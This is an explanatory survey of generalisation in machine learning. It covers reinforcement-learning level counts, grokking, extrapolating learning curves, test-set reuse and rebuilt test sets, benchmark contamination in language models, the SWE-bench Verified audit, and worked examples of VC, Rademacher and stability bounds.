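In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. An agent that plays one level of a game a million times keeps seeing very similar situations, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how much training data it has. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI counted levels instead. They built CoinRun, a platform game that generates as many new levels as needed, then trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on levels they had never played.

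Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on the levels they had trained on. With the basic network, there was still a gap after training on 16,000 levels. A larger network narrowed the gap, as did standard methods for reducing overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

Cobbe and colleagues followed CoinRun with Procgen, a set of 16 generated games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), because results from a single game might be unusual. Agents again overfitted small sets of levels in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, scores on the training levels also improved once the set was large enough, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The researchers suggested that varied levels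 act as a curriculum, in which agents learn skills on easier levels that they need for harder ones.

Later work supports measuring training data by the number of levels. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ishita Mediratta and colleagues trained agents on recordings of play instead of letting them play. These agents did worse on new levels than agents that had learned by playing. Adding recordings from new levels helped them more than adding recordings from the same levels.

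### Test accuracy that rises late

Researchers who plot learning curves usually assume that training is complete at each data size. *Grokking* (2022), by Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a case where it is hard to tell when training is complete. They trained small networks on tables of arithmetic such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. One divided by two is then 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them and had to fill in the rest.

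The network answered nearly all the training entries correctly within 1,000 steps, while its accuracy on the other entries stayed low. After close to a million steps, it answered nearly all of those correctly too. Someone who stopped training at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Power and colleagues called this delayed rise in accuracy grokking. The rise took longer with less data. For one operation, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40% to 50%. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, greatly reduced the amount of data needed.

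The jump in accuracy follows gradual change inside the network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a network that had learned modular addition and found that it combined sines and cosines of the inputs. This mechanism had been developing well before test accuracy rose, and accuracy jumped only as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

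In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Vikrant Varma and colleagues give a reason why the amount of data matters. Memorising more training examples takes larger weights, but the weights a general method needs don't grow with the number of examples. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours memorising below some critical amount of data and the general method above it. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its ability to generalise if training continued on too few examples, and in their experiments it did.

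Grokking depends heavily on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Ziming Liu and colleagues produced it on images of handwritten digits, but they had to start from unusually large weights and use a small training set. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Lucas Prieto and colleagues found that without weight decay, rounding errors can stop training before test accuracy rises, and that networks can grok without weight decay once these errors are prevented. A long delay is therefore not typical of ordinary training, but it shows that a network can still be learning after it reaches perfect training accuracy.

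### How far a fitted curve can be extrapolated

A formula may match every measured point and still be wrong for larger training sets, mostly because the floor is hard to estimate from the early part of a curve. Suppose an algorithm has an error of 20% with 1,000 examples and 12% with 10,000. A power law without a floor multiplies the error by 0.6 for each tenfold increase in examples, which gives 7.2% at 100,000 and 4.3% at a million. With a floor of 8%, the error above the floor falls from 12 points to 4, and the forecasts are 9.3% and 8.4%. Both formulas fit the two measurements exactly. Viering and Loog advise using a formula with a floor for many problems and testing it on training-set sizes left out of the fit.

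Mohr and colleagues ran such a test with 16 formulas. They fitted each one to the early part of a curve and used it to predict the error at the largest training size. One of the 16 was a baseline that keeps the error at its last measured value. The table gives average ranks out of 16, where lower is better.

| Formula | Fitted on sizes up to 5% of the data | Up to 20% | Up to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
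| Power law, no floor | 9.28 | 10.46 | 11.02 |
| Power law with floor | 7.41 | 7.00 | 7.34 |
| Power law with floor and shifted n | 6.48 | 5.98 | 5.65 |
| Morgan-Mercer-Flodin (an S-shaped curve) | 6.91 | 6.10 | 5.59 |
| No change | 7.27 | 6.77 | 5.16 |

The standard power law with a floor did slightly worse than assuming that error would not change, even when predicting 20 times beyond the fitted sizes. Formulas with four adjustable constants did slightly better, but near the end of the curve none beat the no-change baseline. These comparisons are based on ranks, which don't show the size of the errors, and Mohr and colleagues warn that some fits failed for technical reasons. Yan and colleagues found that the typical squared error of a fitted power law was more than ten times larger on non-monotone curves than on monotone ones, even at the sizes used for the fit.

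Forecasts for large language models have been more accurate. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described measuring the loss of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and fitting a power law that levels off at a minimum loss. The law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. This forecast was easier because the loss changes smoothly, the smaller models used the same training method, and the company could choose which sizes to measure. It is also a single success, reported by the company that made the forecast. Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reanalysed earlier results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that task scores improved predictably in only 39% of cases.

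## What happens when a test set is made again

Most of the error rates in the last two sections come from widely used public data sets. Researchers have compared image classifiers on the same photographs for well over a decade, and on the same handwritten digits since the 1990s. Choosing designs by their scores on these sets may have made the published error rates too low. To check, several groups have collected new test sets in the same way as the old ones and run existing models on them.

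### What reuse can do in theory

For one model and 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Now suppose researchers write down k models before anyone looks at the test set, and then test them all. The chance that at least one test error strays by t or more is at most the sum of the chances for the separate models. This rule is called the union bound:

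P( |R_test(f) − R(f)| ≥ t for at least one f ) ≤ 2k · exp(−2mt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln(40k) / 2m). With k = 1,000 and m = 10,000, this is √(10.6 / 20,000), or 2.3 percentage points. This margin applies to every model, including the one that scores best. For a million models it is 3.0 points. Because k appears only inside a logarithm, testing many models widens the margin only slightly, as long as nobody changes the list of models after seeing a score.

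In practice, researchers use the test scores to design their next model, which can inflate scores far more than testing models fixed in advance. Suppose half of 10,000 test emails are spam, and someone submits 1,000 filters that label emails by coin toss. Each filter scores close to 50%. The person then reverses the answers of every filter that scored below 50% and combines all 1,000 into a final filter by majority vote. Each of the 1,000 now agrees with the test labels on about 50.4% of the emails, and these small advantages add up to a test accuracy of about 60% for the final filter. On new emails it would be right only half the time. Its test score is therefore 10 points too high, more than four times the margin for 1,000 models fixed in advance.

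The union bound still applies, but it has to cover every final filter that the scores could have led to. Each score leads to one of two choices, so there are 2^1000 possible final filters, and setting k to that number gives a margin of 18.7 points. Tuning against a public test set for years is a milder version of the same procedure. Researchers couldn't work out from the theory how much milder it is, so they had to measure it.

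### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their new CIFAR-10 test set had 2,000 images. They drew these from the same source as the originals and matched the original keywords within each class. Two of the researchers labelled the new images, a job students had done for the original set.

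For ImageNet, the researchers collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals. Paid online workers viewed the photographs in grids of 48 and picked out those that showed a given class, with at least ten workers judging each photograph. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency. The workers also judged some of the original images, so the researchers could choose ten new images per class with a spread of selection frequencies similar to that of the originals.

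Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed.

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
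| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance cannot explain drops of this size. With 10,000 new images, it would move a score by at most about 2 points, at 99.99% confidence. The later, more accurate models generally lost fewer points, whereas overfitting to the old test set should have hurt them most, because they came from more rounds of tuning. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a model with 90% on the old images would get about 79% on the new ones, and a model with 95% would get about 88%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models could not generalise to even this small change.

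A test that is harder for every classifier would produce the slope of 1.69, so the slope need not mean that better classifiers are more robust. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with the same spread in both test sets, moving to the harder set lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same amount for every classifier. A shift of 0.45 reproduces the new CIFAR-10 accuracies of all seven classifiers in their main table to within half a percentage point, lowering 98.4% to 95.5%, for example, and 85.6% to 73.0%. This close fit suggests that any penalty that grows with tuning is small, although a penalty that affected all classifiers about equally would be hard to detect.

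The researchers also showed how much the choice of images affects accuracy. They built another ImageNet test set from the same Flickr photographs, using the images that workers had picked most often. The average selection frequency rose from 73% to 93%, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set instead of 11.8 points lower.

### Why the new ImageNet was harder

The matched images had an average selection frequency of 73%, compared with 71% for the originals, so by the workers' judgments they should have been no harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching was flawed because ten workers give only a noisy measurement of how recognisable an image is. The researchers compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping the few that land heads every time. Those coins now match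 trick coins that always land heads, but on the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time.

ImageNet's makers had already discarded unclear photographs, but the Flickr pool still contained many, so a Flickr image with a high measured frequency was more likely to have got it by chance. Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 workers per image and found average frequencies of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. Two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points unexplained. In the original workers' data, matching with five workers per image instead of ten widened the gap from 12 points to 14, which also supported their explanation.

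This makes the models look less fragile than Recht and colleagues had suggested. It also limits how much harm reusing the test set can have done on ImageNet. The remaining 3.6 points include the effects of any overfitting to the old test set and any other differences between the images, so overfitting probably accounts for less than 3.6 points, unless the new images were easier in some other way.

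### Lost digits and Kaggle competitions

A better check would use examples set aside when the original test set was made. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, comes close to allowing this. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019) recovered them in *Cold Case* by working out the image processing closely enough to match the known digits one by one.

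| Model | Error on the public 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best combination of networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every model has a slightly higher error rate on the recovered digits, and the models rank in almost the same order. Reuse of the public test set may explain the increase. But all the models were tested on the same public digits, so the increase could also have arisen because those digits happened to be slightly easy.

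Yadav and Bottou explain why a ranking of classifiers can stay reliable even when their scores are not. Suppose one classifier makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, with 160 mistakes in common. The shared mistakes don't affect the comparison. That leaves 40 digits that only the first classifier gets wrong and 10 that only the second gets wrong. A split this uneven would be so unlikely by chance that we could conclude with 95% confidence that the second classifier is better, even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 uses of the test set, the first classifier's error rate is uncertain by half a percentage point, which is too much to distinguish 2.0% from 1.7%.

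Machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle allow the same check on other kinds of data. Entrants see their scores on the public part of a test set during a competition, but the final ranking uses a private part that counts only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final results in 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

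Entries do sometimes overfit the public ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data with nearly 2,000 participants, in which the team in first place on the public ranking finished eighth. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on Kaggle tasks, uses the private rankings because its makers found that entries sometimes overfit the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the competitions where public and private scores differed most. These are the extremes, so they do not contradict the finding that such cases are uncommon.

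*The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, suggests one reason why reusing test sets did so little harm. It proposes a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best, so entrants can't use small chance gains as guidance. On 1,785 real Kaggle submissions, this rule produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers already behave somewhat like this, because they build only on clear improvements. They also note that the networks people train may be too similar to one another to overfit to a test set's quirks, but they could not distinguish between the two explanations with their data.

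### Fresh problems for language models

In all these cases, researchers learned only scores from the test set. A score on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, so it carries at most about 13 bits of information. Language models may learn the answers themselves, because they train on huge amounts of web text, which may include pages with test questions and their worked solutions. The presence of test items, or close copies of them, in training data is called contamination.

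The first rebuilt tests for language models used school arithmetic. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Hugh Zhang and colleagues, introduced GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems in the style of the popular GSM8K test. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while many of the strongest lost almost nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests that memorisation played a part. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned GSM8K problems into templates with new names and numbers. Changing the numbers alone lowered scores. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered them by up to 65%, but this change tests whether a model can ignore distractions more than whether it has seen the question.

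Later studies used harder mathematics. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 competition problems so that the original method of solution no longer worked, and the score of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by 16 points. In *MathArena* (2025), Mislav Balunović and colleagues tested models on competitions as soon as the questions came out. They found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, but the best models also did well on difficult new problems, so contamination did not account for all of their ability.

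Coding agents show similar drops. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests on 89 programming tasks and on versions of them with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. As with ImageNet, the new tasks may be harder. Recht and colleagues could look for a pattern across dozens of models, but we cannot separate difficulty from memorisation using two models that may both have seen the original tasks.

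### Putting the test into the training data

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of contamination directly in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained language models on web text mixed with a known number of copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and number of copies, from none to 3,162.

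They then fitted the loss on the MATH solutions with a scaling law that includes a floor. For models trained without copies, the estimated floor was 3.594. Almost all the models trained with a single copy reached a lower loss. If the fitted law held at every scale, no amount of computing power spent on the clean text could match the effect of one copy. However, floors are hard to estimate from small models, so this comparison is less certain than the drop in loss itself.

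Unlike the loss, the share of problems solved stayed near the clean models' level with up to 10 copies, then jumped at around 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training text. A lower loss means only that each word of the solution has become more probable, but to solve a problem from memory, a model must reproduce a long solution without departing from it. Picking words at random according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one, cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

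The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, which is strong evidence that the models had memorised the solutions. But the clean models solved almost none of the problems, so they were probably too small to show whether a larger model would learn some general mathematics from the same text.

### Near-copies

Developers usually remove test items from training data by searching for matching strings of text, which misses reworded problems. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such near-copies in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They searched 1% of the general training text and all the data from later training stages for passages similar in meaning to test problems. They then used another language model to judge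 whether learning from each passage would be enough to solve the test problem.

Researchers found near-copies of 76% of the problems in the CodeForces test and all the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The standard filters they tried, even combined, would have removed 11% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The MBPP result is not very surprising, since its tasks include flattening a nested list, which programmers do all the time. If users mostly ask for such routine code, a model that learned it from near-copies is still useful to them. The score is misleading only if people take it as evidence of skill on unfamiliar problems.

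The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on near-copies of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of the test. When near-copies made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimated for real data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on passages that were only similar in topic had almost no effect.

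Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because scores on a related test did not improve. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement. They also found no near-copies of MuSR problems in the data they searched, so the experiment shows how near-copies can affect a score but does not show whether they affected Olmo 3's score on MuSR.

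Filtering training data for quality can increase the share of leaked test questions in it. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) found in *GAPERON* that programs which select high-quality web text tend to rate leaked test questions very highly. They also deliberately trained some of their models on test sets. These models became competitive on standard tests, including some that were left out of the training data, but the quality of their writing fell moderately.

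### Leaks that change the ranking

Contamination differs between models, so it can change their ranking, whereas shared reuse of a test set usually does not. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the whole question and its reference answer matched, apart from spacing and capital letters.

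By this measure, 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K had leaked to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and 0.8%. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

The evidence of leaks is convincing, but the new ranking is less so, because it counts every leaked problem as wrong, and a model might have solved some of them without having seen them. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17% under this rule, but it answered about 86% of the problems that had not leaked correctly, and those made up only 20% of the test. Its true score is probably far above 17%, although it may also have memorised some of those remaining problems without writing them out.

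Dropping the leaked problems can also mislead. Suppose a test has 70 easy problems and 30 hard ones. An uncontaminated model would solve 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, for a score of 62%. If all the hard problems leak and the model memorises them, it scores 86%. Dropping them gives 80%, and marking them wrong gives 56%.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately add a few test items to the training data, each a known number of times. The developer can then measure how memorisation affects the model's output, and use this to estimate which other test items the model has memorised and how it would have done on them otherwise. In the paper's simulations, correcting scores this way was usually better than leaving them uncorrected, but the detectors did barely better than chance on items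 that appeared only once in training.

Another approach tries to suppress memorised answers as the model generates its answer. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that earlier methods of this kind looked better than they were, because they corrected too much on some questions and too little on others, and these errors cancelled out.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

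SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of AI coding ability after OpenAI published it in August 2024. The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. For each one, a model receives the code and a description of the problem, and must write a fix that passes tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended replacing that test set. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct fixes. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

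These two faults make each other worse. The percentages imply that at least 82 problems have faulty tests, so a model that solved every other problem but failed these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. A model that had memorised the original programmers' fixes could also pass the faulty tests, because those tests accept the original fixes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more contamination instead of better programming.

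## What the classical bounds say when numbers are put in

Rebuilt test sets suggest that reusing public test sets has distorted the scores of image classifiers only slightly, so networks with more parameters than training images do classify new images well. Classical learning theory is meant to guarantee such results from the training data alone. The guarantee is useful for a small linear classifier. For a large network, its upper limit on the generalisation gap is far above 100 percentage points, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 100 points.

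### A bound for a finite class of models

The simplest bound needs only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. If someone fixed the model f before collecting the n training examples, its training error is an ordinary sample average, so

P( R(f) − R_train(f) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

The earlier version had a factor of 2 because it covered deviations in both directions. Only the case where the training error is too low matters here.

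To cover an algorithm that picks f after seeing the examples, suppose it can return only models from a finite class H, which we fixed in advance and which contains |H| models. By the union bound,

P( R(f) − R_train(f) ≥ t for at least one f in H ) ≤ |H| · exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and taking logarithms gives ln|H| − 2nt² = ln δ. Solving for t, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

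R(f) − R_train(f) ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

This includes whichever model the algorithm returns. Such a guarantee is called uniform convergence. The calculation is the same as for k models on one public test set, with k replaced by |H|, the number of models the algorithm could have returned.

If b bits are enough to write down any model in the class, |H| is at most 2^b and ln|H| is at most 0.693·b. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets the bound as a form of Occam's principle: a model with a description much shorter than n bits is unlikely to fit n examples by luck.

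The bound is tighter when the chosen model makes no training mistakes. A model with population error ε gets all n training examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The same union bound then gives R(f) ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n, without the square root.

### A linear classifier and an image network

A spam filter with ten features has ten weights and a threshold. If each of these 11 parameters takes 32 bits, there are at most 2^352 possible filters. The network is the overparameterised CIFAR-10 classifier that Hardt and Recht describe. It comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). The table uses δ = 0.05, so ln(1/δ) is 3.0.

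| | Linear spam filter | Image network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11 | 1,649,402 |
| Bits, at 32 per parameter | 352 | 52,780,864 |
| ln\|H\| | 244 | 36.6 million |
| Training examples | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Bound on the gap | √(247 / 20,000) = 0.11 | √(36.6 million / 100,000) = 19.1 |
| The same in percentage points | 11 | 1,913 |

If the spam filter misclassifies 3% of its training emails, its population error is at most about 14%, with 95% confidence. If it makes no training mistakes, the sharper formula gives a bound of 2.5%. A test set of 10,000 emails would give a tighter interval, but the bound needs no extra data and is low enough to be useful.

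For the network, the bound is 1,913 percentage points, and the measured gap was 14.25. The formula for zero training error gives a larger bound, 73,200%, because it omits the square root, which lowers the bound only when the number under the root is below 1. We would need 18 million training images to bring the original bound down to 100 points, and about 900 million to bring it down to the measured gap.

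Counting networks that differ only in the order of units within a layer as one model barely lowers the bound. Swapping two units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, but a layer of 512 units has about 2^3,875 orderings, so counting them as one saves fewer than 4,000 of the 53 million bits. To bring the bound below 100 points with 50,000 images, we would have to describe every model in the class in about 144,000 bits, or one bit for every 11 parameters. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds, which a later section covers, get useful numbers by giving some models shorter descriptions than others.

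### Points, lines and VC dimension

Counting bits doesn't work if the parameters are real numbers, because the class is then infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem around 1970 by counting the different labellings that the models give a sample, instead of the models themselves. Two models that label every example in the sample the same way have the same error on it, so they count as one.

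A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. Suppose a classifier draws a straight line in the plane and calls one side spam. Such classifiers shatter any three points that do not lie on one line, because each of the 2³ = 8 labellings can be produced by some line. They cannot shatter any set of four points. If the points form a convex four-sided figure, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. If three lie on a line, no line can separate the middle one from the outer two.

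The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it can shatter, even if it cannot shatter every set of that size. For lines in the plane it is 3. Linear classifiers with d features have VC dimension d + 1, which is also their number of parameters, so the spam filter's is 11. But the two numbers can differ greatly. Zhao's example is a classifier that labels a number x by the sign of sin(ax). It has one parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labelling of suitably chosen points.

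A class with VC dimension k can produce at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k) labellings of n points, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points from n. For k = 3, this allows at most 176 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points, and at most 166,751 of the roughly 10^30 labellings of a hundred. Once n is larger than k, this maximum grows as a power of n instead of doubling with each point.

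To turn this into a bound, the proof compares the training error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of n examples. Only the labellings of these 2n examples matter, and the union bound runs over them. One widely used version is

R(f) − R_train(f) ≤ √( (k(ln(2n/k) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n )

For the spam filter, k = 11 and n = 10,000, so the bound is √(97.9 / 10,000), or 9.9 points. This is only slightly better than the 11 points from counting filters with 32-bit weights, but it also covers filters with real-valued weights.

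### VC dimension of neural networks

Most modern networks use piecewise-linear units such as the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, found how fast the VC dimension of such networks can grow. The largest VC dimension of any network with W parameters and L layers lies between

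c · W · L · log(W/L) and C · W · L · log W

for some constants c and C. In the worst case, then, the VC dimension grows faster than the number of parameters, and by this measure a deep network has even more capacity than its parameter count suggests.

Bartlett and colleagues also give an upper limit on the VC dimension with explicit constants. A plain network that decides whether a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels shows a cat, using three hidden layers of 512 ReLU units, has 1,730,561 parameters, and their formula limits its VC dimension to about 116 million. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the limit falls to about 55 million, because the network can represent at most 2^(55 million) different models and shattering k points needs at least 2^k. The VC bound above falls below 100 percentage points only when n is at least 2.7 times the VC dimension. Even if the VC dimension were as low as the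 number of parameters, this would require 4.7 million images.

When k is much larger than n, the theory can't rule out that the network can produce all 2^(2n) labellings of the two samples. With 50,000 training images, the VC bound is then √(69,319 / 50,000), or 118 points. This is much lower than 1,913 points, but equally uninformative because it is still above 100.

### Rademacher complexity and stability

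VC dimension considers the most favourable set of points for shattering, which may look nothing like real data. Rademacher complexity uses the actual examples instead. Give each example a random label σ, either +1 or −1, and find the model in the class that matches these labels best. If h(x) is a model's answer, also +1 or −1, then

R_n(H) = the average, over random labels and samples, of the largest (1/n) · Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) for any h in H.

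The sum is the share of labels the model matches minus the share it gets wrong, so a class whose best model typically matches 60% of random labels has a complexity of 0.2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class has a gap of at most R_n(H) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). A class with a single model has zero complexity, so the bound reduces to Hoeffding's inequality.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the complexity is close to 1 for networks that can fit random labels perfectly, as theirs did in an experiment described in the next section. With 50,000 examples, the bound is then about 100.5 points, so using the real images instead of the worst possible ones does not help if the class contains every setting of the weights.

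Uniform stability is a property of the algorithm rather than the class. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant γ if replacing any one training example changes its loss on any possible test example by at most γ. The expected gap is then at most γ, and Zhao cites a high-probability version that is useful if γ shrinks about as fast as 1/n. Some algorithms achieve this, such as those that minimise a suitable convex loss with a penalty on large weights. Zhang and colleagues object that γ does not depend on how the data are labelled. Their network had a gap of about 90 percentage points when the labels were random, so γ must be about 0.9 or more, which is too large to give a useful bound on the gap for correct labels.

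### Why the theorems are still correct

The theorem is true, even though a bound of 1,913 points looks like a mistake. It applies to every source of data, including sources from which no algorithm could learn much.

Such a source can be built from a class with a VC dimension of 1.65 million, which shatters some set of 1.65 million points. The source draws examples at random from this set, and a coin toss fixes each point's label in advance. Some model in the class fits all these labels perfectly. But a training set of 50,000 misses about 97% of the points, and its labels don't help predict the others, so any algorithm has an expected population error of at least 48.5%, even if its training error is zero. This is the no-free-lunch argument again, with 1.65 million points in place of eight emails. A better proof might lower the bound from 1,913 percentage points, but a guarantee that covers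 every source of data can't be much below 50.

If the model class contains a perfect model, the best achievable worst-case error is of order k/n, where k is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples, or a constant if k is larger than n, according to Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, proved lower limits that hold for any algorithm and depend on the VC dimension and the error of the best model in the class. The upper and lower limits roughly agree, so the classical theory is nearly right about worst-case error.

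Common problems are much easier than the worst case. The label of a photograph depends on its content, and new photographs with similar content tend to have the same label. The classical bounds cannot take this into account, because they must also hold when the labels are random.

Assuming realistic data would not be enough to make uniform convergence bounds informative, however. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can give any labels to n different inputs with d features. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, so about 203,000 parameters are enough for 100,000 images. Given two separate samples of 50,000 real photographs each, some setting of the weights therefore labels every image in one sample correctly and every image in the other incorrectly. Its error is 0% on one sample and 100% on the other, so its population error differs from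 at least one of these by 50 points or more. A bound that limits the difference between sample and population error in both directions, for every setting of the weights, therefore cannot be below 50 points, even for ordinary photographs. A smaller bound has to use some information about which settings training finds.

### Early measurements on small networks

For small learners, the bounds can be fairly accurate. In *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro (1992) compared them with the average error of networks trained on simple artificial tasks. Their conference paper, *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, describes two pairs of tasks.

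In the first pair, a network with 50 inputs and no hidden layer had to learn a rule. In the binary version, the inputs were zeros and ones, and the right answer was 1 if more than half of them were ones. In the real-valued version, the inputs were numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer was 1 if they added up to more than 25. Cohn and Tesauro used training sets of 40 to 500 examples and trained 20 networks for each size. They trained each network until it got every training example right, discarded the few runs that never did, and tested the rest on 2,048 new examples. Since the training error was zero, the test error was an estimate of the gap.

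With binary inputs, the error fell exponentially as the training set size n grew, but with real-valued inputs it fell in proportion to 1/n, as in the worst-case theory. To check the fits, the researchers added realistic noise to each fitted curve and refitted the resulting artificial data. For the binary task, the exponential curve fitted the real measurements better than it fitted 40% of its artificial data sets, compared with only 6% for the 1/n curve. For the real-valued task, the figures were 14% for the exponential curve and 40% for the 1/n curve.

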